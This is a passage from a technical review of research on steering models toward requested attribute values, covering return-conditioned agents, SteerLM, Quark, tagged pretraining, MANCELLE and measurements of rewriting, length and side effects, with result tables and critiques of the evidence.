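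SlimDT averaged 82.6 on nine robot-movement datasets, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. On six datasets of robot-hand tasks it averaged 53.1, compared with 32.2. The 53.1 is inflated because it uses the best of eight variants for each dataset. The best single variant averaged 48.3, still a large improvement.

These scores don't show that SlimDT follows requests more closely, because the experiments used only one high target per task. An agent that played well regardless of its target would have scored just as well.

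### Requests for more than the data contain

Ding and colleagues designed their Bayesian method, described earlier, to help agents learn from low-scoring episodes how to reach high target scores. The method also chooses its own target at each step.

They compared three ways of setting the target for the Walker robot:

| Target at each step | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
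| The highest return in the data | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| The highest return, minus rewards so far | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| The highest return with at least a 10% estimated chance | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |

Choosing a plausible target helped most on medium-replay data, where good episodes are scarcest, and made almost no difference when half the data came from an expert. Replacing the Bayesian part with an ordinary return-conditioned network lowered the medium-replay score to 67.1, so both parts of the method contribute.

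Across nine robot datasets, the full method averaged 83.2, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. On Atari, with 10% of the full dataset, the full method scored 1,239 in Breakout, compared with 294 for the Decision Transformer. But in Seaquest it scored 7.1 to the Decision Transformer's 7.2, perhaps because the data contain little good play.

Ding and colleagues also found that achieved returns generally matched the targets. This is weaker evidence of control than Chen and colleagues' test, because the model chose the targets itself. The result shows that the model can predict its own performance, but not that a user could request a mediocre performance and get one.

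Some requested scores require an action that is missing from the recorded data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test this in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, using a task with only one situation. The agent chooses a number a and receives a reward of 1 − a². The best choice is 0, but the data contain only numbers above 0.5 or below −0.5, so no recorded reward reaches 0.75. The Decision Transformer had trouble going beyond these examples, and replacing its preset target with a predicted one didn't solve the problem.

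Lin and colleagues' solution is to train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each action. The Decision Transformer proposes an action, and the program repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

new action = old action + η × slope of the estimated value

where η sets the size of each move. The agent then uses the action with the highest estimate. This let it choose numbers missing from the data. When they added the method to a stronger relative of the Decision Transformer, it improved the score in every environment they tested except one large maze.

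The one-situation task suits this approach because the reward follows a smooth curve, which the critic can extrapolate correctly into the gap. The approach also needs actions that can change by small amounts, such as how hard a robot pushes, so it does not carry over directly to text, where each action is a choice among discrete words.

### Choosing the action closest to the request

A critic can also help an agent reach a moderate target, as in Doctor, a method by Pei and colleagues. At each step, the program takes the user's target and samples several others close to it. The model proposes an action for each, and the critic, a value network, estimates the return each action would lead to. The agent then performs the action whose estimate is closest to the user's target.

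The error at each step has a simple limit:

error ≤ gap + 2ε

The gap is the distance between the target and the true value of the best proposal, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. The factor of 2 appears because the network can underrate the best proposal and overrate another, each by as much as ε. More proposals can shrink the gap, but they don't reduce the value network's errors.

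Pei and colleagues removed the highest-scoring episodes from the Hopper and Walker medium-replay datasets, then requested returns across the whole range, including the missing part. The Decision Transformer often missed its target where examples were scarce. Doctor stayed closer to the requested return across most of the range. When the target was higher than any return in the remaining data, Doctor tended to choose the proposal with the highest estimated value, which is reasonable when it may be unable to reach the target.

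As the limit suggests, Doctor behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned model with two proposals, and its tracking improved as the number rose to 300. Each decision took 0.013 seconds, slightly longer than the Decision Transformer's 0.010.

They also tested Doctor with and without the value check on three "medium" datasets:

| Robot | Average error without the check | Average error with the check |
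|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 28.6 | 12.0 |

The improvement for Hopper is within the variation between training runs, but the other two are large enough to suggest that the check helps.

Agents can still miss low targets. In a small maze where the agent earns more for being near a goal, Pei and colleagues requested returns of 10, 40 and 80 and got 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. Some of the miss at 10 may be unavoidable, because a return of 10 over the 300 steps of an episode means staying about 3.4 units from the goal, and the maze may be too small for that.

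### What a single score can show

These experiments measure success more cleanly than most tests on text because the environment calculates the return by a fixed rule, so a miss can't be due to a rater's mood or a biased scorer. But many of the papers report only how well the agent scored with a high target. To find out whether the target controls the agent, researchers also have to request low and middling returns, as Chen's, Tanaka's and Pei's teams did.

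Paster and colleagues point out that most of the standard benchmarks, including Atari and the simulated robots, are almost deterministic. Good tracking on them is therefore weak evidence of good tracking on tasks where luck matters, though this is less of a problem for a single written reply. An agent can also adjust its actions based on the return it still needs, while a model with a fixed humour label gets no running score as it writes.

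The largest limitation of these experiments is that they test requests for only one number, the agent's total score. An agent that earns exactly 50 points has met the request however it earned them, so the experiments can't reveal side effects. They also can't show what happens when a user combines two values that never appeared together in training.

Pei and colleagues use EpiCare, a simulation of medical treatment, and measure harmful events separately from the clinical return, because a higher return alone doesn't show that a treatment policy is better. Changing the target return made the same model treat patients more cautiously or more aggressively, which also changed their risk of harm.

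## Experiments with language models trained on attribute labels

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM much as other researchers had tested agents, by requesting several values of one attribute, in this case toxicity, and measuring the result. They took a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, randomly selected 100 from the group with the most inappropriate replies, and used only the opening turns. They then set toxicity to 0, 3, 6 and 9 and scored SteerLM's replies with Perspective, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or disrespectful.

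| Requested toxicity (0–9) | Average Perspective score (0–1) | Rise from the previous setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | – |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.104 | 0.008 |

The averages are in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the range is narrow. ChatGPT-3.5, which has no toxicity setting, averaged 0.066, and SteerLM at its maximum setting averaged only 0.104. More than half of the rise comes between settings 0 and 3.

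This doesn't prove that SteerLM undershot, because the two scales measure different things. SteerLM's 9 is whatever its own scorer labels 9, while Perspective estimates a probability. SteerLM met the request exactly if the training replies labelled 9 would also average 0.10 on Perspective, but it fell far short if they would average 0.7. A polite explanation of how to steal a car might also seem toxic to some raters but get a low Perspective score. Running SteerLM's own scorer on the new replies would have shown whether the model produced what it was trained to produce.

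Very different behaviour can also produce the same average, and the difference would matter to a game developer who wants a rude character. The rise from 0.063 to 0.104 could mean that every reply became slightly ruder, or that about five replies in 100 became extremely toxic (0.9) and the rest stayed the same.

The range may have been narrow because the training data had few examples of the kind of reply requested. If Dong and colleagues kept their benchmark defaults for the other attributes, they asked for a reply with top quality and maximum toxicity but no violence and nothing inappropriate. Few replies in the training data would probably have fit that description.

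### Reward tokens and good/bad tags

Two earlier methods reduced toxicity by a much larger factor, but the researchers compared them with untreated models rather than with other settings of the same model.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, start with GPT-2 and repeat three steps. First, the model writes continuations of many prompts, and a scorer rates them and adds them to a pool. Second, the program sorts the pool by score, splits it into five equal groups, and gives each group its own *reward token*. Third, the model trains to reproduce each continuation given its prompt and token, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. In the next round, the model writes new continuations given the highest-scoring group's token.

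The test used 10,000 harmless-looking prompts, with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of the prompts, and Quark did so for 3.5%. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, reached 4.4%, and its text was somewhat less fluent than Quark's. Perspective supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so Quark could have learned to get better scores without writing less toxic text. But human raters also found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

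Lu and colleagues also compared the five tokens with each other. At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best, so the tokens met the weakest standard of success across the whole range. But toxicity also fell under every token as training went on. Each token marks a rank within a changing pool, so the middle token doesn't stand for a fixed level of toxicity. Such tokens suit a developer who wants the least toxic text possible better than a user who wants a particular level.

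Equal groups have the advantage that each token labels a fifth of the data, so none is rare overall, but a token can still be rare for a certain kind of prompt. When Lu and colleagues used the same method to request positive text, 95.0% of continuations were positive after neutral prompts, but only 46.6% were positive after prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. The result for these prompts was similarly low with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, at 43.1%.

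Low-scoring examples were useful in training even though nobody asked the model for low-scoring text. When Lu and colleagues trained on the best group alone, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the text became much more repetitive. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few examples left.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used labels from the start of training. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored each sentence, and a tag before the sentence marked it as good or bad. When prompted with the "good" tag, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without tags. Again, the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output.

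Tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. This makes sense because tagging a whole document "bad" for one insult also trains the model to treat the document's harmless sentences as bad.

Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models with the same tags, on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. This reduced toxicity much less than pretraining with the tags did. They conclude that a model should learn good behaviour from the start instead of learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. But the fine-tuned models saw at most half as many tagged tokens, so some of the difference may come from the amount of tagged text and not from when the models saw it.

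### Why predicted labels beat human ones

SteerLM adds its labels late, in fine-tuning, and for answer quality they still made a large difference. Dong and colleagues built up the method one step at a time and had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 questions alongside ChatGPT-3.5's answers. Each row keeps the changes above it:

| Version of the model | Score as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's |
|---|---|
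| Fine-tuned without labels | 79.7 |
| With human labels | 96.2 |
| Trained only on the 3,400 replies with the highest quality rating | 98.1 |
| With the scorer's labels instead of human ones | 102.7 |
| With more conversations, mostly from HH-RLHF | 103.7 |
| With a second round of training on its own replies | 104.2 |

Adding labels to the same replies produced the largest gain, 16.5 points. A model trained without labels imitates good and bad answers alike, while one trained with labels can respond to a request for quality 9. The request therefore clearly affects the output at the top of the scale.

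Switching from human labels to the scorer's predictions added another 4.6 points. Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of rating noise. This is plausible because noisy ratings give some mediocre replies a 9.

However, about half of the 4.6 points came from a drop in ChatGPT-3.5's grades. SteerLM's total rose only 2.4%, from 634.75 to 649.75, while ChatGPT-3.5's fell from 646.75 to 632.50, even though ChatGPT's answers hadn't changed. GPT-4 graded the two answers together, so a better answer from SteerLM may have made ChatGPT's look worse.

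Length could also explain part of the gain. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and the finished SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193. If the scorer overrates long replies more than human raters do, its labels would train the model to write longer answers when asked for quality 9. GPT-4 would then rate those answers higher because the labels had a new bias, not because they were less noisy.

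A fairer test of the noise explanation would be to train a third model on the average of several people's ratings for each reply, which would reduce the noise without adding a scorer's biases. If this model matched the one trained on predicted labels, noise would be the likely explanation. Whatever the explanation, the comparison measures answer quality at only one setting, so it can't show whether predicted labels make a model better at producing requested values such as humour 6 or toxicity 3.

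### Training the model to hit the request

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues propose SteerLM 2.0 to correct the original method's failure to penalise replies that miss the requested values. SteerLM 2.0 trains a model to approximate the ideal conditioned model from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a reply's ordinary probability by its chance of having the requested values.

An ordinary model fine-tuned without labels supplies the first factor, and a scorer supplies the second. Wang and colleagues' scorer outputs a single number for each attribute, such as 3.2 for helpfulness, and not a probability for each level. They therefore spread this score across the levels with a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to a fixed range, and chose its width to match the ratings in their data. For a score of 3.2 out of 4, the curve's standard deviation is about a third of a point, so most of the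 probability goes to levels near 3.2.

Nobody can compute the ideal probabilities for every possible reply, so Wang and colleagues work with samples. They take 20,000 prompts and have the original SteerLM write ten replies to each. Every reply gets a weight:

weight = P(reply | prompt) × P(requested values | prompt, reply) ÷ Q(reply | prompt, requested values)

where Q is the probability that the original SteerLM gave the reply. Dividing by Q corrects for the fact that SteerLM writes some replies more often than others. The program rescales the weights for each prompt so that they add up to 1, which gives each reply a target share. It calculates the current model's shares in the same way, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets:

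loss = Σ target share × log(target share ÷ current share)

Here is a simplified case with three replies that the labelled and unlabelled models find equally likely:

| Reply | Chance that it has the requested values | Target share | Current share | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60% | 33% | Becomes more likely |
| B | 0.3 | 30% | 33% | Becomes slightly less likely |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | 33% | Becomes much less likely |

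The original SteerLM's second round would have relabelled reply C and kept it as a correct example, but SteerLM 2.0 makes it less likely.

The method still depends on the ten samples. Their target shares add up to 1 even if every reply misses the requested value, so training then favours whichever reply missed least. Long replies are also a problem because small differences per token multiply. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.02 per token, a 300-token reply's weight changes by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, which could outweigh how well the reply fits the request.

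Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of this. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score rose from 8.17 to 8.24 and then 8.28. Since they also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, some of this small gain may reflect the choice. Three other benchmarks stayed flat or fell slightly:

| Benchmark | Original SteerLM | SteerLM 2.0, second round |
|---|---|---|
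| MT-Bench | 8.17 | 8.28 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.592 | 0.591 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| Arena Hard | 39.3 | 39.1 |

None of these benchmarks compares requested values with achieved ones. Wang and colleagues note that in theory they should sample many combinations of values, but they trained on only one because they wanted good answers: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Even the verbosity request is a weak test, because the average reply in HelpSteer2 already has a verbosity of 2 and is about 1,490 characters long. SteerLM 2.0's answers averaged 1,472 characters, but an ordinary fine-tuned model with no verbosity setting averaged 1,514. A request for verbosity 0 or 4 would have been much more informative.

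### Requests for values that training left out

In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) removed part of an attribute's range from the training data and then asked the models for values in that part. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The attributes were sentence length, the star rating of a Yelp review, and how much the model changes a question when paraphrasing it.

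They also varied how the network receives the number:

- **Learned vector:** each value gets its own vector, which training adjusts.
- **Waves:** a fixed formula turns the value into points on waves of different frequencies.
- **Direct number:** the network receives the value itself.
- **Repeated number:** the network receives many copies of the value.

For length, they trained on sentences of up to 20 words and requested 21 to 30. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error:

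| Form of the request | LSTM: exact length | LSTM: typical error | Transformer: exact length | Transformer: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | 10.0% | 14.0 words | 11.1% | 13.3 words |
| Waves | 8.9% | 6.3 words | 13.3% | 8.5 words |
| Direct number | 93.3% | 0.3 words | 62.2% | 0.7 words |
| Repeated number | 100.0% | 0.0 words | 7.8% | 5.8 words |

The learned vectors fail, as the theory predicts, because training never adjusts the vector for an unseen length, so the network's response to it is arbitrary. Giving the length directly as a number lets the network continue a pattern it learned on shorter sentences.

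An arbitrary response can be the opposite of what the user requested. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained on reviews with two to five stars and then requested one star. With learned vectors, the LSTM wrote a one-star review 1% of the time, and its mean squared error was 15.8. The largest possible squared error is 16, for a five-star review, so nearly all its other reviews must have got five stars.

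The direct number reduced the mean squared error to 2.7, and the repeated number reduced it to 1.7. But only 20% and 35% of the reviews, respectively, matched the request exactly. Extrapolating upwards was even harder. After training on one to three stars, no method produced the requested four or five stars more than 20% of the time, though even requests within the training range succeeded only about half the time. These rates are rough because the classifier that assigned the stars was right only about 65% of the time.

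Length probably worked better than stars because the network also received a running measure of the text's length so far, much as a Decision Transformer receives the return still to come. It could therefore learn to stop when the running length equals the requested length, a rule that works equally well for 15 words and 25. The network received a similar measure for edit size, but none for stars. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick also expected very positive or negative reviews to need words that the model hadn't seen in training. Humour and helpfulness are more like stars than like length in both respects.

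The direct number was the most reliable option overall, but it didn't always work. When controlling edit size, a transformer trained on small edits did no better on large ones with the direct number than with learned vectors, although the repeated number halved its mean squared error. When paraphrasing questions at an unseen length, an LSTM given the direct number produced the exact length 94.9% of the time, while a transformer did so 1.1% of the time.

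Using the direct number could also make control worse inside the training range. Transformers trained on sentences of 7 to 30 words produced a requested length in that range 48.7% of the time with the direct number and 87.4% of the time with waves. A developer may therefore have to choose between accuracy on familiar values and sensible behaviour on new ones.

A large pretrained model may handle new values better than these small networks did, because its pretraining text may have included those values. The ordinary text used to pretrain SteerLM's base model, for example, included every digit.

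### A separate channel for the settings

In all the methods so far except Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick's, the settings are part of the text that the model reads. Castillo and colleagues gave the settings a separate input from the start of pretraining. Their MANCELLE models have an encoder that reads only the settings, so the text can't change its output. A decoder reads that output along with the text and writes the next token.

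The settings are features of the coming passage, such as a topic or a style. Castillo and colleagues found them by running the training text through another language model and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often have a recognisable meaning. They filtered and grouped 65,536 of these parts into 844 features. For each passage, the encoder receives one list of features that are present and another of features that are absent. Each feature is either on or off, so users cannot set humour to 6, for example, although they can vary the strength of the whole request.

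A model could learn to ignore such a list if the earlier text already made the next passage predictable. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and joined the pieces to other documents. At these joins, the earlier text is a poor guide to what follows, so the model has to rely on the listed features. The splicing also gives the model examples of features in contexts where they would rarely occur. In a smaller model, splicing raised the score for following a request at full strength by about 12%.

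When a user doesn't request any features, the model uses the ones it predicts for its next passage. When a user does, the model blends the requested features with its prediction according to a strength setting. At a strength of 0 the requested features have no influence, and at 6 they replace the prediction entirely.

Castillo and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts that they had kept out of training, each combined with ten unrelated instructions. A language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

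| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Combined score for instruction and fluency | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

Full strength works fairly well and reduces quality only slightly, but the effect grows very unevenly as the slider moves up. Half strength gives only about a tenth of the full effect, and nearly three-quarters of the full effect comes between 4 and 6. A user who moved the slider from 0 to 2 would probably think it was broken. The unevenness may be because the encoder receives only the highest-ranked features, so the user's features have no effect until they outrank the model's own.

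The grades are approximate. On 150 replies, the grader gave the same concept score as human annotators 60% of the time, but two humans agreed with each other only 54% of the time.

### Comparison with SteerLM-style labels

Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia, an ordinary model of similar size, to take SteerLM-style labels. Its prompt listed up to four features, each with a level from 0 to 10. Another version received a written instruction describing the concept. The researchers trained both versions on the same 361,018 conversations they had used to train MANCELLE to follow concepts in chat.

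| Model | Form of the request | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE | Features computed from example texts | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE | Features predicted from a description by a small trained network | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| MANCELLE | Features whose names resemble the description | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Pythia | SteerLM-style labels, chosen by resemblance to the description | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
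| Pythia | Written instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

MANCELLE's best score is higher than the SteerLM-style model's, but that score came from a more informative request, based on a set of example texts for each concept. When both models had to choose features by resemblance to a one-sentence description, the SteerLM-style model did about as well on the concept and better on everything else. So the separate channel doesn't clearly make a model follow ordinary requests more closely. The channel's clearer advantage was that requests kept more of their effect when other text in the prompt conflicted with them.

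The written instruction got the highest concept score. Castillo and colleagues point out that this comparison favours Pythia, because it received instructions in the same form during training and testing. MANCELLE was trained on features taken from the reply itself, but a user has to request features before any reply exists. In the three MANCELLE rows, the same model did noticeably better when its features came from real text, which suggests how much this difference matters.

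Translating a description into features can even reverse a request. When Castillo and colleagues described a concept as something to avoid, MANCELLE included more of it, apparently because the description still resembled the concept's features. Reversing the numerical request worked much better.

### What the smaller model gave up

Pythia and MANCELLE differ in their pretraining data as well as their design, so Castillo and colleagues also compared two more closely matched models. They trained a 412-million-parameter MANCELLE model and a 399-million-parameter ordinary model on the same documents with the same recipe. MANCELLE reached a concept score of 1.51, while the ordinary model reached 0.76 when the prompt asked for the concept and 0.93 with extra fine-tuning for each concept. One other method reached 1.43, but only by making the text almost unreadable.

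This is good evidence that training on the features helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the separate channel, because the ordinary model never saw the features. A third model that read the same features as ordinary text throughout pretraining would show whether the benefit comes from the channel or from the features themselves.

The cost in general ability was much higher for the small model:

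| Test | MANCELLE, 3 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | MANCELLE, 412 million | Ordinary model, 399 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.317 | 0.338 | 0.154 | 0.221 |
| Easy science questions | 55.0% | 59.6% | 23.4% | 35.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.0% | 38.6% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Programming | 14.0% | 15.2% | 1.2% | 10.4% |

Castillo and colleagues attribute the larger model's small loss to repetition, since it saw its training data almost ten times. Repetition can't explain the small model's loss, because the ordinary model saw its data a similar number of times. The number of parameters in the decoder can't explain it either, because an ordinary model with the same decoder and no encoder had only 286 million parameters and still scored 0.213 overall. The experiments compared one pair of models at this size and a less closely matched pair at the larger size, so it's unclear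 whether the loss shrinks as models grow.

### New combinations and their side effects

The 100 concepts were new mixtures of the 844 features already familiar to MANCELLE, and were often attached to prompts where those features don't belong. An average concept score of 1.31 out of 2 suggests that the model can often handle such mixtures.

SteerLM might still fail on an unusual label string. "Loans and mortgages" can be combined with almost any subject, but helpfulness 4 and correctness 0 place conflicting requirements on the same sentences. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick varied one attribute at a time, and Lu and colleagues left control of several rewards to future work. A direct test would be to train a model on data where two values each occur often but never together, then request both.

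Adding a concept can also damage the answer. When MANCELLE was asked why Kobe beef is expensive, with loans and mortgages as the concept at full strength, it generated a reply describing the beef as a high-risk asset for high-frequency trading. The instruction score doesn't catch this error because it measures whether a reply is on topic, not whether it is true.

The preparation of the training data gives a rough idea of how common such damage is. Castillo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question with a concept woven in, and told it not to change the answer if only one was correct. Where there was a correct answer to check, 14.6% of the replies contradicted the same model's plain reply. They removed these replies, but another side effect remained. The median reply with a concept was 1,167 characters long, compared with 338 for a plain reply, so a model trained on them can learn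 to write more than three times as much whenever any concept is requested.

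## Measurements of general-purpose models asked for more or less of an attribute

People usually ask general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama for an attribute in ordinary words, such as "slightly more formal", and developers didn't necessarily train these models on attribute labels. This makes a failure harder to interpret. For SteerLM, humour 6 meant whatever the scorer labelled as 6. "Slightly more formal" has no such definition, so a tester has to pick a measure of formality that the model may never have been trained on. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a request occurred in it.

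### A test with 2,048 rewriting requests

Chang and colleagues applied their split of errors into miscalibration and side effects to a simple task, rewriting a text that the user supplies. A program scored four attributes by fixed rules:

| Attribute | What raises the score | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Longer sentences and words with more syllables | Grade 2.8 | Grade 12.9 |
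| Formality | More nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles; fewer pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Longer stretches of text before words repeat too often | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | More words | 78 words | 1,509 words |

The ends of each scale mark the middle 95% of 8,303 news articles, novel extracts, Reddit posts and television recaps.

Benchmarks drawn from real chats contain mostly common requests, such as making a text longer and more formal. To cover rarer ones, such as making a text shorter and more formal, Chang and colleagues chose 64 texts spread roughly evenly over the possible scores and gave each text 32 random goals. Each goal required changing three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7 and keeping the fourth the same. The prompt used the word "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Because these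 words are vague, the program sorted the results into the same bands before calculating errors.

One of their later examples shows how the scoring works, with exact values instead of bands. A news article about the singer Natalia Kills scored 0.703 for difficulty and 0.568 for formality. The goal was to lower formality to 0.004 and leave difficulty unchanged. A model rewrote the opening as "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter", and its version scored 0.970 for difficulty and 0 for formality. The requested change was 0.564, so

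miscalibration = 0.004 ÷ 0.564 = 0.007

side effects = 0.267 ÷ √(0.267² + 0.568²) = 0.43

The model changed formality by almost exactly the right amount, but it also raised the text's measured reading difficulty by 2.7 school grades. It added so many filler words that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, and the difficulty formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word in average sentence length. Most readers would probably find the chatty version easier to read.

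The four fixed rules make the results easy to check, but they measure only surface features of a text and don't always match a reader's judgement. When Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare originals with rewrites, it agreed with the rules 84% of the time on length, 73% on both difficulty and formality, and 67% on diversity. Guessing would give about 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak judge, so these figures don't show how far the rules are from human opinion. The results also don't show how well the models would control humour or helpfulness.

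### Stronger models still had large side effects

Chang and colleagues tested GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini. All of these date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the models people use now.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Choosing random levels for every attribute gave 0.770, but even returning every text unchanged would give roughly 0.65, judging by the size of the requested changes. So the best models covered only about a third of the distance to the requested levels.

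Larger models were better at changing attributes by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects fell much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median, at 0.718 of all movement, which means the text moved slightly further at right angles to the request than towards it. Movement in a random direction would typically score about 0.9.

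The name "side effects" is a little misleading here, because the measure also counts it when the requested attributes change in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for formality and length to rise by 0.4 each, and the model raises formality by 0.4 and length by only 0.2. Its side-effect score is 0.32, even if it changes nothing else. Three of the four attributes were requested, so some of the 0.718 must come from such mismatches.

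Unwanted changes were clearer when requests mentioned difficulty but not formality. When Llama 3.3 70B made a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. Its median steering error was also higher when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (0.535) than in the same direction (0.404). GPT-4.1, Qwen3 32B and the larger DeepSeek model also did worse when the user wanted opposite directions.

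We would expect this if the training data contained few texts that are formal but easy to read, or if a confounder such as the writer's profession linked the two attributes. But without the data, nobody can prove that an opposed request is out-of-distribution. The request may also be harder for any writer, since formal nouns are often long words. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether people find it harder too. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a model with public training data, count how often each combination occurs, and check whether the error rises as the count falls.

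Chang and colleagues compared the models' unrequested changes with the correlations in the source texts. Many of the correlations had the opposite sign to the changes, which suggests that the models weren't just preserving patterns in the text they received. They call this result preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that the changes reflect patterns from the models' training.

Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity instead of its prompt, also has side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how changing each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided, so that strengthening behaviour A increased B while strengthening B reduced A. A simple correlation between A and B can't explain these cases, because it would have the same sign in both directions. *How Controllable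 Are Large Language Models?* (2026) goes beyond Chang and colleagues' surface attributes, covering personality as well as language features, and found that control weakened as the requested behaviour became more specific.

### What reduced the errors

Better prompts improved the amount of change but did little to improve its direction. Chang and colleagues' standard prompt for Llama 3.1 8B included an instruction not to change anything else. When they replaced this instruction with specific advice, such as combining short sentences, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every prompt they tried. Giving the model a value on a 1–10 scale helped only slightly, so a number isn't enough if the model hasn't learned what the scale means.

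Next they sampled several rewrites and kept the one closest to the goal. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1 with one attempt. Small models can therefore produce better rewrites than they usually do. But each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a scorer for every attribute the user cares about, which is easy to build for length but not for humour.

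Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more common. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either difficulty or formality and rewarded it for a small steering error. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests about new texts, so the figures aren't comparable with the medians above:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
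| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, but all of the improvement came from miscalibration. Side effects rose slightly.

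The untrained model's low side-effect score is unimpressive, because a model that returns a text unchanged has a miscalibration of exactly 1 and no side effects, and the untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986. It copied the text word for word in 13% of cases. After training, it stopped copying and made much larger edits, with about the same share of unwanted movement.

The last two rows show why a developer has to reward reducing both parts of the error. A model rewarded only for hitting the requested attribute value had more than twice the side effects, while a model rewarded only for avoiding side effects became much worse at making the change the user wanted.

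The trained model could also raise formality without raising reading difficulty. For example, when asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the untrained model replaced short words with long ones, which added about seven school grades to the difficulty. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the difficulty fell slightly overall.

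Chang and colleagues take a second result as evidence of better separation. Before training, the side-effect score was 0.216 when both attributes had to move in the same direction and 0.330 when they had to move in opposite directions. After training, the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap almost disappeared, but mainly because side effects increased on the easier, same-direction requests.

### Requests for a certain length

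Length is the easiest attribute to check, because a program can count words and nobody disputes the result. Even so, models can miss a length request by a wide margin. *LongWeave* (2025) asked models for texts of four lengths, measured in tokens:

| Model | 1,000 requested | 2,000 requested | 4,000 requested | 8,000 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 650 | 803 | 917 | 948 |
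| DeepSeek-R1 | 559 | 747 | 1,078 | 1,558 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 700 | 1,139 | 1,749 | 2,385 |

Every increase in the requested length produced longer texts on average. But when the length requested from GPT-4o grew eightfold, its output grew by less than 50%.

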